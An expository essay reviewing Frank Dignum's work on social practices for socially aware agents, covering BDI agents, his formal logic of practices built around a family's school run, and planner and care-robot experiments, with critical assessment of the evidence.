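# Frank Dignum's use of social practices as a foundation for socially aware agents

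## Why Dignum and his colleagues start from the social situation and not from goals

A social practice is a shared, routine way of doing something in a given setting, such as taking the children to school, having lunch at work or sitting through a lecture. Sociologists use the idea to explain how people get through most of a day together without negotiating every step. Since 2014 a small group of computer scientists has been trying to build this idea into robots and software agents (programs that choose their own actions). They hold that an agent dealing with people should first work out what kind of social situation it is in, then reason about its own goals within that situation.

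Frank Dignum has held the Wallenberg chair in socially aware AI at Umeå University in Sweden since 2019. According to his staff page, Umeå University's *Frank Dignum*, he received his doctorate from the VU in Amsterdam in 1989 and then worked in Swaziland, Portugal and the Netherlands.

*Real AI is Social AI*, Umeå University's 2020 profile of Dignum, illustrates the problem with a negotiation program. The program could find the best possible deal for its user and force it on the other side, or it could concede something so that the other side leaves happy and wants to deal again. A program that reasons only from the goal of winning the current deal has no grounds for conceding anything, unless a programmer has included future deals in that goal.

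### The BDI agent

Dignum criticizes the BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from its beliefs, its desires (goals) and its intentions (the plans it has committed to). The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have a distinct role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, agreed for an engineering reason. The world changes while a program is deliberating and acting. A program that reconsiders everything at each step wastes time it could spend acting, while one that never reconsiders carries on with plans that no longer make sense. Storing an intention lets the program stick to a course of action and reconsider only when something significant happens. In their air-traffic system for Sydney airport, the agent that sequenced the landings kept to its schedule, even if the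 wind shifted, until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its slot.

Their interpreter repeats one cycle:

1. The agent reads its queue of events and lists the options they open up.
2. It deliberates, which here means that it selects some of those options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, it performs that action.
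5. It adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. It drops the desires and intentions it has fulfilled, and the ones it now takes to be impossible.

The options come from a library of plans that a programmer has written. Each plan has an invocation condition, which is the event that triggers it, and a precondition, which is the situation that must hold for the agent to carry it out.

In this cycle, other people can appear in the agent's beliefs, as aircraft and wind do, but they have no special place in the design. Rao and Georgeff noted that researchers in sociology and distributed AI already doubted whether three attitudes were enough, and they claimed only that the three were necessary in real-time domains.

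### The 2014 argument: no social module

In *From Autistic to Social Agents*, Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014) proposed a new set of core elements to "replace the BDI approach". The title borrows a metaphor from *Curing Robot Autism*, which the roboticist Gal Kaminka had published a year earlier. Kaminka complained that researchers tack social rules onto working robots one task at a time, and he challenged the field to find general building blocks of social intelligence.

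In their 2014 paper, Dignum and his colleagues argue that sociality is fundamental to people's motives and reasoning, not an addition to rational planning. A designer who adds a social module to a BDI agent is therefore building the wrong thing. An agent needs motives for reaching social goals as well as practical ones, and its designer has to model the social effects of every action alongside the practical effects.

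The paper's main example is a reviewer for a scientific conference who has to deliver a review by 25 November. Reviewing takes a lot of time, and both the explicit rewards for punctuality and the punishment for lateness are small. If reviewers weighed the effort against these rewards and punishments, many would be late. Yet they generally seem to meet the deadline. Dignum and his colleagues say that reviewers follow the norm because it is a norm, as long as most others follow it too, and because they want to be respectable members of the programme committee. Reviewers also break the norm when they have an acceptable reason, such as a partner in hospital, but a party usually doesn't count as one.

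This example is weak evidence, because the paper has no figures on when reviews arrive, and a defender of BDI can answer that respectability is just one more thing reviewers desire. It is more useful for showing what a designer would have to write down. In this group, punctuality earns respect, and a hospital visit, but not a party, counts as an excuse. These are facts about the group that a reviewer's list of goals does not contain.

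For the replacement core the paper turns to the psychologist David McClelland, who distinguished four basic human motives besides biological ones like hunger:

- Achievement is the drive to reach goals. BDI agents implicitly have this motive only, and in a narrow form, since people also try to achieve things like being the most helpful member of a group.
- Power is the drive to have an impact on the world, including on other people.
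- Affiliation is the drive to seek company and keep up good relations.
- Avoidance is the drive to stay away from conflict and from situations that depart too far from what one expects.

The motives limit each other. Affiliation keeps the pursuit of power within acceptable bounds, and avoidance limits how far achievement pushes a person to try new ways of doing things.

As part of its identity, an agent sees itself as a member of several reference groups, such as a family or a profession. Each group brings roles, norms and typical behaviour that the agent can use as shortcuts. In this paper, values are criteria for ranking pairs of situations. Two situations may rank one way on environmental friendliness and the other way on comfort, and the agent's priorities among its values determine which ranking it follows. Because values are so abstract, they also let an agent stay consistent across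 groups whose norms are hard to compare.

Dignum and his colleagues therefore reject a fixed loop through every component. Motives influence choices at many points, and people do little deep thinking in most social situations. Someone at work who gets hungry around 12:30 goes to the canteen out of habit and because the others go too. Dignum and his colleagues call for layers of deliberation, reserving careful reasoning for cases that need it, such as violating a norm to protect a value. They sketch this design but do not build it, and the paper does not mention social practices.

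Gert Jan Hofstede of Wageningen University, who wrote the 2014 paper with Dignum and Rui Prada, has his own line of research on group life and agents. The three had shared a fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study. Hofstede (2017), in *GRASP agents*, argues for making agents "social first, intelligent later" and builds their social core from groups, rituals, affiliation, status and power. He relies on the sociologist Theodore Kemper, who holds that people want to receive status (attention, respect, love) and to give it, and turn to power when they get less than they feel they deserve. In a simulation by Hofstede, Dignum, Prada and others, agents built on these ideas reproduced status differences between the sexes that depended on how far a culture accepts the use of power. Hofstede's starting point is close to Dignum's, but he bases it on drives and groups.

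### Where social practices come in

Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum, also a computer scientist, introduced social practices into this work in *Contextualized planning using social practices* (2015), a chapter written for COIN 2014, a workshop on norms and organisations in agent systems at the same Paris conference. They keep the demand that social context should be the foundation of deliberation, and add the social practice as a unit for describing that context.

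Dignum's unit of analysis comes from social practice theory, a body of sociology that explains social life through practices and not through individual choices or social structures alone. In *Social Practices*, Dignum (2022) traces the theory from Pierre Bourdieu and Anthony Giddens to Andreas Reckwitz and Elizabeth Shove, with contributions from Theodore Schatzki. He draws from them the intuition that life is cyclic. People eat every day, go to work from Monday to Friday and shop once a week, so it is useful to sort recurring situations into types and attach a usual way of behaving to each type.

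Following Reckwitz and Shove, Dignum divides a practice into three elements. The school run shows what each one covers.

- Material is everything physical. It includes the car, the school bags, the route, the morning hour and the bodies of the parents and children.
- Competence is the skill and knowledge that the practice requires. People expect a parent to be able to drive, and expect the children to get into the car before it leaves. The exact route and the conversation on the way are open.
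- Meaning is what the participants take the practice and its parts to signify. Letting the child whose birthday it is sit in front marks that child as special. Driving a big SUV may signal wealth, and going by bike may signal concern for the environment.

Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, admit that meaning is much vaguer to program than the other two elements of a practice. They also distinguish practices from conventions and norms. Everyone has a reason to follow a convention, such as driving on the left, because coordination is best when all do. A norm, such as stopping at a red light, usually prescribes one specific act. A practice is looser than either. For example, people who walk into a room with rows of chairs for a presentation sit down, although they could just as well stand and nobody has shown that sitting is best.

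Shove puts the practice at the centre and treats individuals as its carriers, whom a practice must "recruit" in order to be performed at all. Dignum starts from the individual instead and asks how an agent can use a practice to decide what to do. The COIN chapter describes this as an addition to the sociology and makes no claim to explain or revise it. Dignum's version loses Shove's idea that people reshape a practice each time they perform it, because for simplicity he takes practices as given and fixed. The sociology therefore supplies a vocabulary and a plausible picture of routine, but it does not by itself show that an agent with a list of practices will behave well.

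### The tanker fire

The COIN chapter makes its case against goal-driven agents with a scenario from a training game for emergency crews. A truck carrying fluids has collided with a car and there is a fire. The firefighter is an agent in 2APL, a BDI-based programming language that Dastani (2008), in *2APL*, describes in full. A rule in 2APL has a goal on the left, then a condition on the agent's beliefs, then a plan. In simplified notation the firefighter has these rules:

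```
handlecrisis   <- victim    | { inform(medics); save(victim); extinguishfire }
handlecrisis   <- true      | { extinguishfire }
extinguishfire <- chemicals | { use foam }
extinguishfire <- true      | { use water }
```

The agent tries rules in order and uses the first one that applies. If there is a victim, it calls the medics, saves the victim and then fights the fire. Otherwise, it goes straight to the fire.

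If the medics cannot be reached, the first plan fails at its first step. According to the chapter, the agent then moves on to the second rule, whose condition is always true, and starts fighting the fire while the victim is still there. A programmer could add a guard so that the second rule applies only when there is no victim, but then the agent stops altogether, because the first rule has failed and the guard blocks the second. The programmer also needs more guards as more facts matter. Ten yes-or-no facts about an incident allow 1,024 combinations, and giving a sensible response to each relevant one would take a great many rules.

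Dignum and Dignum trace the trouble to the first rule's use of "victim" both to identify the kind of incident and to state something that must be true before the plan can work. They propose separating these uses. A context condition is a fact about the situation that determines which practice, and so which plans, are relevant. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out a particular action or plan. The agent checks the context conditions first and keeps only the relevant plans. It then checks the preconditions to see which of those plans it can carry out.

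In the chapter's own version of the tanker fire, the practice has the firefighter find out about chemical hazards, then evacuate victims, then put out the fire. An agent that can't contact the medics is still in a situation where victims come first, so it would look for another way to get the victim out. Separating the conditions keeps the agent from switching to the wrong plan, but if the library has only one rescue plan and that plan fails, the agent is as stuck as it was with the guard.

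The Dignums also reject the opposite design, case-based reasoning, in which an agent looks up the most similar past situation and adapts what worked then. Two nearly identical situations can call for different first steps. For example, what a crew should do first depends on whether the truck driver is uninjured and can tell them what is in the tank, or is unconscious. Covering all such differences would take an enormous number of cases, and in crisis management nobody can collect them by trial and error. The chapter presents social practices as a middle way because they supply the usual course of action without requiring a complete description of the scene.

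### How much the example proves

Dignum and his colleagues acknowledge that these cases show less than they first appear to. They do not claim that 2APL is unable to represent them. Dignum repeats this concession eight years later with a version in which a frozen car needs an external power cable. The agent cannot attach the cable, but it still loads the children into the car, which will not start.

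Dastani's account of 2APL supports the concession but raises a doubt about the first failure. When an action fails in 2APL, the whole plan is blocked and the failed action stays in place so that the agent can repair it. Unmet goals persist, and Dastani says that the agent can use them to select a different plan, which the tanker story relies on. But 2APL also keeps track of which rule produced which plan, to avoid making several plans for one goal, so the firefighter might keep the blocked plan and never turn to the fire. 2APL also has plan repair rules, which replace a failed plan with another. With such a rule, if a plan beginning with a call to the medics failed, the agent could call the police instead and carry on with the rest, which would get the victim out. The chapter mentions that 2APL can rewrite plans, but does not try this on its example.

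The remaining claim is about modularity and efficiency, and the modularity half is fairly convincing. Rao and Georgeff had already praised BDI plans for being modular, because a programmer can add a plan for a special situation without changing the others. They had also separated a plan's trigger from its precondition. But their trigger is an event or a purpose, so the type of situation still ends up in the precondition with everything else. If thirty plans make sense only when there is a victim, grouping them by situation lets the programmer write that test once instead of thirty times.

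The claim about efficiency is still a conjecture. An agent that has ruled out most of its plans has fewer to consider, but recognising the situation also takes computation, and the chapter doesn't measure either effect.

### Replace BDI, or extend it?

A defender of BDI can make a strong case for extending it. Researchers have long added social concepts to BDI agents. The BOID architecture added obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions, and organisational models such as OperA and JaCaMo specify which roles exist and what each role must or may do. With roles, an agent knows what to expect from a doctor or a shopkeeper it has never met. With norms that allow exceptions, it could handle the reviewer's hospital visit. Its goals and commitments stay explicit, so a programmer can check why it acted as it did. Teamwork research offers a precedent. Kaminka recounts how programmers in the 1990s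 grew tired of patching their agents with coordination rules for each task, and how general teamwork software such as STEAM then proved useful across many applications. Kaminka uses this history to show that general social mechanisms are feasible, but it also suggests that programmers didn't have to abandon goals and plans to build them.

The Dignums reply that norms added in this way have tended to be ad hoc. Dignum and colleagues think programmers implemented norms differently in each system because the underlying agents lacked the social motives that make sense of norms, and that the resulting behaviour was sometimes counterintuitive. The COIN chapter adds that each new layer of social context complicates BDI deliberation and often makes it too slow for real-time settings. It cites earlier work in which agents did better when they used norms while planning than when they filtered finished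 plans through them. This is a good argument for bringing social context in early but a weaker one for giving up BDI, since a BDI agent can also consult norms while it plans.

In practice, Dignum has settled on something close to extending BDI. The 2014 paper proposes replacing BDI, but says near its end that the new ingredients include the traditional BDI components "placed in richer contexts". The COIN chapter, from the same conference, states outright that practices do not replace the deliberation of BDI agents and serve as background and patterns for it. By 2019 Cranefield and Dignum were writing of "extending the traditional BDI deliberation cycle", and they implemented the extension in working code for a simulated care robot.

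The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent should start from the social situation or from its goals. Dignum and Dignum (2020), in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, still want agents that are "not primarily goal or utility driven". In the architecture they sketch, the agent matches its context to standard behaviour, and it deliberates about motives, values and goals when the context is uncertain, unfamiliar or unusual. The agent's own needs also lead it to look for contexts, as when a lonely person seeks out friends, so goals are not just a fallback.

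More recently, in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) recommended BDI to builders of agents based on large language models, because explicit goals and commitments make it possible to predict and verify an agent's behaviour. They also want the design to include norms and roles, and they warn that treating norms as mere constraints misses their point. For example, people accept that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, and an agent that cannot tell this from ordinary speeding has not understood the speed limit.

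## How a social practice is described and how an agent reasons with it

Dignum (2018), in *Interactions as Social Practices*, first tried to describe practices precisely enough for a program to use, with a lecture as the example. The fuller 2022 version uses a family's school run. Fred and Madeleine are the parents of Carlos and Claire, and Fred normally drives the children to school on his way to work.

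### The school run in four blocks

Dignum sorts the sociologists' material, competence and meaning into four blocks that are closer to what a programmer needs.

- Context covers who and what is there. It has roles (father, mother, child, neighbour), the people who fill them, the time, the places, and resources such as the cars, bikes, coats and school bags. It also has affordances, which are the actions that an object makes possible. A car affords transporting five people, and a sweater can sometimes replace a coat because it affords warmth.
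- Meaning covers what the practice is for and what people read into it. The purpose is that the children are at school on time. Going by car promotes self-enhancement (roughly, one's own standing), and going by bike promotes self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). Counts-as rules give physical actions a social meaning. For example, arriving on time counts as respect for the teacher.
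- Expectations cover how the morning usually goes. They include the plan pattern, which is the ordered phases of the practice, and norms, such as wearing seat belts. They also include what Dignum calls strategies, which are small routines such as the parent checking the children's belts. The practice starts when breakfast is over, or at 8:30.
- Activities cover the actions that people may take, such as driving, cycling or singing, and the competences that everyone assumes. The parent can drive and knows where to park, and the children can get from the car park into the school.

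The names and cars belong to one family's instance of the practice. Another family could use the same description with different people and vehicles.

### Conventions, norms, scripts and organisations

Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) point out in *Social rules for agent systems* that breaking a practice has different consequences from breaking a convention or a norm. Breaking a convention inconveniences the person who breaks it. For example, a pedestrian who keeps left where everyone else keeps right will bump into people. Someone who breaks a social norm by stopping in the middle of the street to greet a friend may not be inconvenienced, but passers-by may tell him to move aside. In a practice such as football, players who find only one goal on the pitch can agree to play with one without doing anything wrong. When something unexpected happens in a practice, the participants adapt, switch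 to another practice or carry on without one.

A script is a fixed sequence of steps with slots to fill in. Someone following a script for going to work takes the car. The social practice of going to work also includes the other usual means of transport and the weather, so in a bad storm a person can use it to decide whether to take the train or stay at home. Scripts also lack the social meanings that actions have in a practice.

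An organisation imposes its structure from above. A school, for example, can appoint a teacher to supervise the gate and require that teacher to do it. Fred's routine developed over many mornings, and he isn't failing in a duty if Madeleine drives one day. Dignum's earlier logic of organisations described the results that members must bring about and left the means to them. For practices he uses a logic with explicit actions, because practices develop from things people repeatedly do.

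### The logic

Dignum first summarises the use of a practice in two informal rules:

```
Perceive(resources) ⇒ Expect(activities) ∧ Expect(competencies)
Done(activities)    ⇒ physical(postconditions) ∧ social(postconditions)
```

When Fred sees the children, the bags and the car at the end of breakfast, he expects everyone to get ready and assumes they know how. The physical effect of the trip is that the children are at school. The trip also has a social effect, which is that the family has shown the teacher respect. Fred can't observe this effect, so he infers it from the practice.

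The plan pattern for the school run is a formula:

```
γφ = γ1φ1 ; ((γ2φ2 ; γ3φ3 ; γ4φ4) + γ5φ5)
```

Each γ stands for the actions in one phase, and the φ after it stands for the state the phase is meant to reach. A semicolon means "and then", and a plus sign means "or".

| Phase | Actions (γ) | Purpose (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the children and the bags | The children are ready with their bags |
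| 2 | Everyone gets in the car, then the parent drives | The car is at the school |
| 3 | Park the car | The car is in a safe place |
| 4 | The children get out and go into school | The children are at school |
| 5 | The children go to the neighbour, who drives them | The children are at school |

The family gets ready, and then either the parent drives, parks and lets the children out, or the neighbour takes them. The γφ on the left stands for the whole pattern, whose purpose is to have the children safe and at school before nine.

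Within a phase, people can do as they like. Fred chooses the route, and the children may sing or talk about football. A designer who splits the phases more finely leaves less freedom, and one who specifies every action ends up with an ordinary fixed protocol.

The other definitions need some notation. `[a:α]φ` means that φ is certain to hold after person a performs action α. `DO(a:α)` means that a performs α next, `B_a` means that a believes something, and `Goal_a` means that a wants it. `CB` is common belief among everyone involved: all believe it, all believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

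```
purpose(a:α, c, φ):
    CB( Salient(a:α, c) ∧ DO(a:α)  →  Goal_a(φ) ∧ B_a([a:α]φ) )

strategy(φ, DO(B:γ), sp):
    CB(CB_B(φ)) ∧ CB(active(sp))  →  CB(DO(B:γ))

countsas(c, r:α1, α2):
    throughout c, for anyone a in role r,
    if [α2]φ then [a:α1]φ ∧ CB([a:α1]φ)

feasible(sp):
    at least one course of action fits the plan pattern from start
    to end, and for each action in it some participant is able to do it
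```

The purpose of an action is the result that everyone takes the person to be aiming at. A context c is salient if it is the most specific context in which the action takes place. When a lecturer raises her hand to quiet the room, she intends two results, her raised hand and the students' silence, but only the silence is the purpose. Similarly, Fred and the children all believe that he is driving to get them to school. Dignum prefers purposes to landmarks, the states that participants expect to reach along the way, because a purpose also gives the reason for reaching a state.

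A strategy is an expectation about what someone will do next. If everyone believes that group B believes φ and that practice sp is under way, everyone believes that B will do γ. For example, once the children are in the car, everyone expects Fred to drive off. Strategies also let the family move from one phase to the next without discussion. Dignum borrows the term from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's grammar of rules, in which a strategy specifies who does what and when, and a norm adds that they must, may or must not do it. Sitting in the back is therefore a strategy for the younger children, while wearing a seat belt is a norm.

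Under a counts-as rule, the physical action α1 brings about everything the social action α2 would, and everyone believes this. The rule holds only in its context, since raising a hand means something different in a classroom than at an auction.

Feasibility is a minimum check that a practice can work. It requires that people be able to act in the present situation, not just that they have the skill. Fred knows how to drive, for example, but he isn't able to when he has no car. Dignum's 2018 test for a "useful" practice was stricter, because it also required that people could complete the practice without breaking its norms. The 2022 version makes compliance with norms a separate property. Practices that people already perform are automatically feasible, but a designer who writes a new one has to check that it is feasible.

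### From noticing to acting

Frank and Virginia Dignum outlined the agent's deliberation in 2015, and Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2015) explored how an agent's social identities could help to structure it as well. Applied to Fred, who already intends to get the children to school, it runs as follows:

1. Fred perceives that breakfast is over, updates his beliefs and goals, and recognises the school run.
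2. The practice directs his attention. He assumes that the children will fetch their bags, so he doesn't plan for every way they might behave, but he checks for the bags at the end of phase 1.
3. If only one action fits, he takes it. With everyone belted in, he drives off without weighing alternatives.
4. If several actions fit, he plans as a BDI agent would, using his motives and goals but only the beliefs and rules that matter in this practice. If there are roadworks on the usual route, he plans another one.
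5. If events no longer match the practice, he reconsiders which practice he is in.

Several practices may fit the same scene. The Dignums suggest that the agent could pick the one most likely to further its goals, or the one that has gone well most often in the past. They don't think any one method is best. The salience rule in the logic helps only when one context lies inside another, as the school run lies inside family life. If Fred takes a work call while driving, the two contexts overlap and neither contains the other, so both count as salient.

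*Social Practices for Social Driven Conversations in Serious Games* (Augello, Gentile and Dignum, 2022), written for a 2015 conference, uses probabilities to choose which practice applies. Its agent is a hospital doctor who hears a knock at the door. For each practice, the designer builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts make others more or less likely. In a consulting room during consulting hours, a patient consultation is more probable than an emergency, so the doctor expects a patient before knowing who is outside. If the visitor is wearing hospital clothing, the doctor reconsiders. If the facts don't single out one practice, the agent interacts with the user to get more information.

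This procedure is more realistic than a fixed trigger such as 8:30, but the designer has to supply the probabilities. Augello and her co-authors leave learning them for later versions. In 2022 Dignum still listed efficient matching of perceptions to practices as future work. All the later steps depend on that match, because an agent that picks the wrong practice will look for the wrong things and expect the wrong behaviour.

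### When Fred's car does not start

Suppose the children are ready, Fred gets into the car, and it doesn't start. In the earlier example, the 2APL agent went on to load the children into a car that could not move. But Fred knows what the car was for, so he looks for another object whose affordances include driving the children to school and finds Madeleine's car. He changes the vehicle and keeps the rest of the plan. The children already have their bags, so he doesn't need to repeat phase 1.

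Dignum's walkthrough stops there, but the plan pattern allows another solution. If Madeleine's car has gone, Fred can still achieve the purpose by sending the children to the neighbour. Cycling is listed among the possible actions and has a value attached to it, but no phase of the plan pattern includes it, so an agent that kept strictly to the pattern would not use the bikes.

Dignum's logic doesn't fully support this story. His rule for affordances is that a person in the right role can perform an action if an available object affords it. Fred's broken car is still there, and the description still lists it as affording transport, so by this rule Fred can drive it. To avoid this conclusion, the agent first has to learn that the car no longer affords driving, and Dignum gives no rule for how it learns this. He leaves "affords" and "available" undefined because he thinks they belong in a theory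 of physical objects.

Availability also means only that the object is present. In Dignum's introduction, Fred's partner normally picks up a colleague and drives to work in another direction. If Fred takes her car, he gets the children to school but leaves his partner and her colleague without their usual ride. A socially aware agent should notice this, but the description of the school run doesn't include her commute.

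### Does everyone know which practice they are in?

Dignum adds an axiom, a statement that the logic assumes without proof:

```
active(sp) → CB(active(sp))
```

Whenever a practice is under way, everyone involved shares the common belief that it is. Fred can therefore act on his expectations without first asking the children whether they are going to school, and he can rely on them to understand what he is doing.

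The later axiom also excludes an ordinary kind of misunderstanding that Dignum had already helped to describe. In a scenario that Augello and colleagues analyse, a patient arrives expecting to see her own doctor. When the doctor greets her as a patient of Dr Aarts, she is surprised and has to switch from "consulting my doctor" to "consulting an unknown doctor". If the new doctor fails to introduce himself at the start, she takes it as disrespect. Until she switches, she and the doctor have different ideas of what is going on, so under the axiom neither practice could be active with both of them taking part.

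Research on conversation suggests that people have to keep repairing their shared understanding. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared 12 languages from 8 families and found a common system in which a listener signals trouble and the speaker repairs the message. A review, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), gives the rate from that study as about one repair every 1.4 minutes. This rate doesn't show how often people mistake the practice itself, because it covers problems with single utterances, and two people can mishear each other while agreeing that they are in a medical consultation. The review also cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people started fewer repairs when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent,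 so a robot that wrongly assumes common belief may get less help in discovering its mistake.

The formal model also rules out false beliefs. It represents a person's beliefs by linking each state of the world to the states that the person considers possible. Dignum requires every state to have at least one such link, every link to run in both directions, and every chain of links to be matched by a direct link from its first state to its last. Together these conditions link every state to itself, so a person always considers the actual state possible and never believes anything false. If everyone believes that Fred will drive off, he will. This makes a strategy a guarantee, although Dignum says elsewhere in the paper that expectations carry no guarantee. Logics of belief usually drop the two-way condition to allow false beliefs. Dropping it here would let someone wrongly believe that a practice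 is under way, but the axiom would still prevent a participant from missing one that is.

In *Modelling Human Routines*, Mercuur, Virginia Dignum and Jonker (2020) identify common belief as a main difference between Frank Dignum's model and their own. They think a single shared practice suits short-term coordination, including between people and agents, because such coordination depends above all on everyone agreeing on the context. This is a good reason to want agreement, but it doesn't show that a person and a newly installed robot will agree.

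Their own model for simulating societies gives each agent a personal view of an activity and a separate view of what others think. An agent can believe that it commutes by skateboard and that most people commute by car. In *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices*, an earlier version, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2018) noted that people need less shared understanding to go through a door than to play football. Agents in this model can disagree and be wrong about each other. But the model stops at what an agent thinks the group believes, so it leaves out the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs that lets Fred count on everyone's cooperation.

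### Practices that change

Dignum keeps practices fixed in both formalizations, and in 2022 he builds this restriction into the definition of a practice. He defines a general practice from its instances, which here are the individual mornings. The instances may differ in their meanings as long as they share a core, but they must all have the same roles, plan pattern, norms and strategies. If the family starts cycling in the spring and the plan pattern gains a cycling phase, this counts as a different practice, and the logic cannot express that the old one changed.

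The logic also can't express how a practice begins. Mellema and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a walk during breaks at work, a private habit that becomes a social practice when coworkers start to join regularly. They conclude that agents need a way of learning which practices have been useful and whether the others did what was expected. Dignum suggests adding probabilities to the logic, since people tend to repeat what has worked, but he doesn't develop the idea.

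A fixed description of a social practice may be good enough for a robot that works with one family for a few weeks. If the robot stays for several years, the children will start walking to school by themselves, and someone will have to rewrite the description.

### Where the descriptions come from

Describing even the simple school run takes more than a dozen kinds of entry. Dignum says that in his group's experience it is still "relatively simple" to get practices from a system's intended users, because people know their practices well and can describe the parts precisely when asked. This is his reply to the expected objection that practices are too complex to obtain for real systems. Designers can also watch people perform a practice, or reconstruct parts of it from an organisation's paperwork. Once an agent has some general practices, it could learn new ones from them.

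This reply has little support. Dignum reports no study in which users described a practice and someone checked the result, and he says he has not yet specified a method for collecting descriptions. Augello and colleagues based the medical example on scenarios that other people had already written for a training game, not on interviews with users. This shortcut is sensible, but it works only where such material exists.

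There are also reasons to expect difficulty. Norling (2008), who proposed a method for eliciting the knowledge needed for BDI models of human behaviour, called building such models "a non-trivial task" and noted that published reports seldom explain how their builders did it. Mellema and colleagues, including Dignum, consider social practices perhaps the hardest social rule to implement, partly because many aspects of them are implicit. People may find it easy to list the car, the bags and the seat belts, but much harder to report what they do without noticing. Mercuur and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually interrupts others without being aware of it. If asked to describe a conversation, that person would probably not mention the interruptions.

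## Tests in a planner and in a BDI agent program

The closest evidence on whether social practices make deliberation more efficient comes from an experiment with a planner, a program that builds a course of action from a description of what each action requires and changes. In *Planning for Human-Agent collaboration using Social Practices*, Miller, Dignum and Dignum (2018) gave a planner two simple practices and compared its planning time and plans with those of a planner that had none.

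### A robot and a human stack blocks

In the task, a human and a robot build a tower of four cubes with a pyramid on top. Each can reach some of the blocks. They can pick up a block, stack it, put it on the table or hand it over. They can also steady the tower for each other or ask the other to do something.

The robot has to plan even though it can't control the human. In *Planning for a Single Agent in a Multi-Agent Environment Using FOND* (2016), Muise, Felli and colleagues proposed treating whatever the other agents do next as one of several possible outcomes of the robot's own action. For example, after the robot puts down a cube, the human may stack another one, hand one over or ask for help, and the robot needs a response to each. The planner therefore produces a policy, which assigns an action to each situation the robot might reach, rather than a single list of steps.

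Miller and colleagues used this planner in three conditions:

- In the baseline, the robot has no social practice and plans for every contingency.
- In the turn-taking condition, the two agents act one at a time and the human places the pyramid.
- In the unstacking condition, the same rules apply, and the agents also take apart any blocks that are already stacked before they start building.

The planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal, so Miller and colleagues express a norm by splitting each action it covers into a compliant version at the ordinary cost and a violating version at a higher cost. For example, if stacking a block costs 1 and doing so out of turn costs another 5, the robot will act out of turn only if waiting would add more than 5 to the cost of the plan. To encode turn-taking, they add facts that record whose turn it is and who comes next. The rule about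 the pyramid adds a penalty if anyone but the human stacks the last block.

Giving norm violations a penalty fits the idea that people can break a norm when they have a good enough reason. But the planner can use only the penalty to decide whether to break one. Miller and colleagues say that taking turns promotes politeness and placing the last piece promotes achievement, yet neither value appears in the encoding.

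They treat landmarks more strictly. A landmark divides the actions into those that are possible only before it, those that are possible only after it, and those that are possible at any time. For the unstacking routine, the landmark is a fact called "unstacked", which they add to the conditions of the actions. In simplified form:

```
pick up a block from another block   requires  not unstacked
pick up a block from the table       requires  unstacked
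stack a block on another block       requires  unstacked
```

An extra action, which belongs to neither agent, checks that all the blocks are apart before starting the building phase. The robot can break a norm and take a penalty, but it has to reach every landmark.

### Faster planning, sometimes longer plans

Both practices made planning faster. When the two agents take turns, only one can make the next move, so the number of options at each step is divided by the number of agents. This reduction compounds over several steps. If each agent has three possible moves, there are six options per step without turns and three with them, which over five steps gives 7,776 possible sequences without turns and 243 with them. The real reduction is smaller, because many sequences lead to the same arrangement of blocks and the planner doesn't have to treat them separately.

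This saving depends on the human's cooperation. The planner penalizes out-of-turn moves but doesn't rule them out, so it presumably saves work by not preparing for them. If the human reaches in early, the robot may have no response ready and need to plan again. Miller and colleagues report that practices speed up replanning too.

The unstacking routine also simplified planning but made some plans longer than necessary. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C, and B already stands on C. In the baseline, the robot picks up A and stacks it, which takes two moves. Under the routine, someone must lift B off C, put it on the table, pick it up again and put it back before adding A, which takes six. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the size of the policies, since the best solution often leaves correctly placed blocks alone.

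The speed-up is believable, but it is not specific to social practices. Any rule that removes options shortens a search, even an arbitrary one such as always using the leftmost block first. A practice is better than an arbitrary rule only if people follow it, because then the robot ignores moves that people seldom make. Miller and colleagues describe unstacking first as the type of simplification that humans make, but leave experiments with people to future work.

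A robot could also narrow its search by reasoning about goals. Muise and colleagues used the other agents' goals and possible actions to pick out their plausible moves, and found that modelling these goals improved the solutions. The block experiment compares practices with a planner that considers every contingency, so it doesn't show whether knowing the practice is better than guessing well what the partner wants. Comparing practices with goal reasoning would bear more directly on Dignum's case for starting from the situation.

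Miller and colleagues also conclude that plans based on practices are more robust, and more acceptable to people because they follow familiar patterns. Both may be true, but planning time, policy size and plan length don't measure robustness or acceptability. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effort needed to set up a practice. Miller and colleagues list automatically feeding a description of a practice into the planner as future work.

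### A care robot's morning

The planner in the block experiment only had to find a plan. A BDI agent already has goals and a library of plans, and it has to reconcile them with what a practice leads people to expect. Cranefield and Dignum wrote a program that does this in Jason, a language for BDI agents.

Their simulated robot looks after a disabled man who lives alone. It wakes him, serves him coffee and reads the newspaper aloud while he looks at the pictures. The patient is a second Jason agent, whose mood depends on how he wakes up.

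Without a social practice, the robot has three plans for waking the patient, which it tries in order: say "Good morning sleepyhead!", shake him, or open the curtains and wait for daylight to wake him. Talking never wakes this patient but shaking does, so the robot never opens the curtains. Being shaken leaves him in a bad mood, and he reads the newspaper with the robot for only 20 time units. If daylight had woken him, he would be in a good mood and would read for 40. The robot's first plan for stimulating his mind, playing Mozart, also fails.

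Cranefield and Dignum then give the robot a practice called the morning routine, with four landmarks:

| Landmark | What has to come first | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is awake | Nothing | The robot opens the curtains |
| The patient has taken his pills | He is awake | The patient takes them |
| The coffee is served | He is awake | The robot makes coffee from a pod |
| The patient is mentally stimulated | He has taken his pills and has his coffee | Both read the newspaper |

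The practice leaves out the plans that go badly. It also puts the activities in an order, which the robot's separate plans do not.

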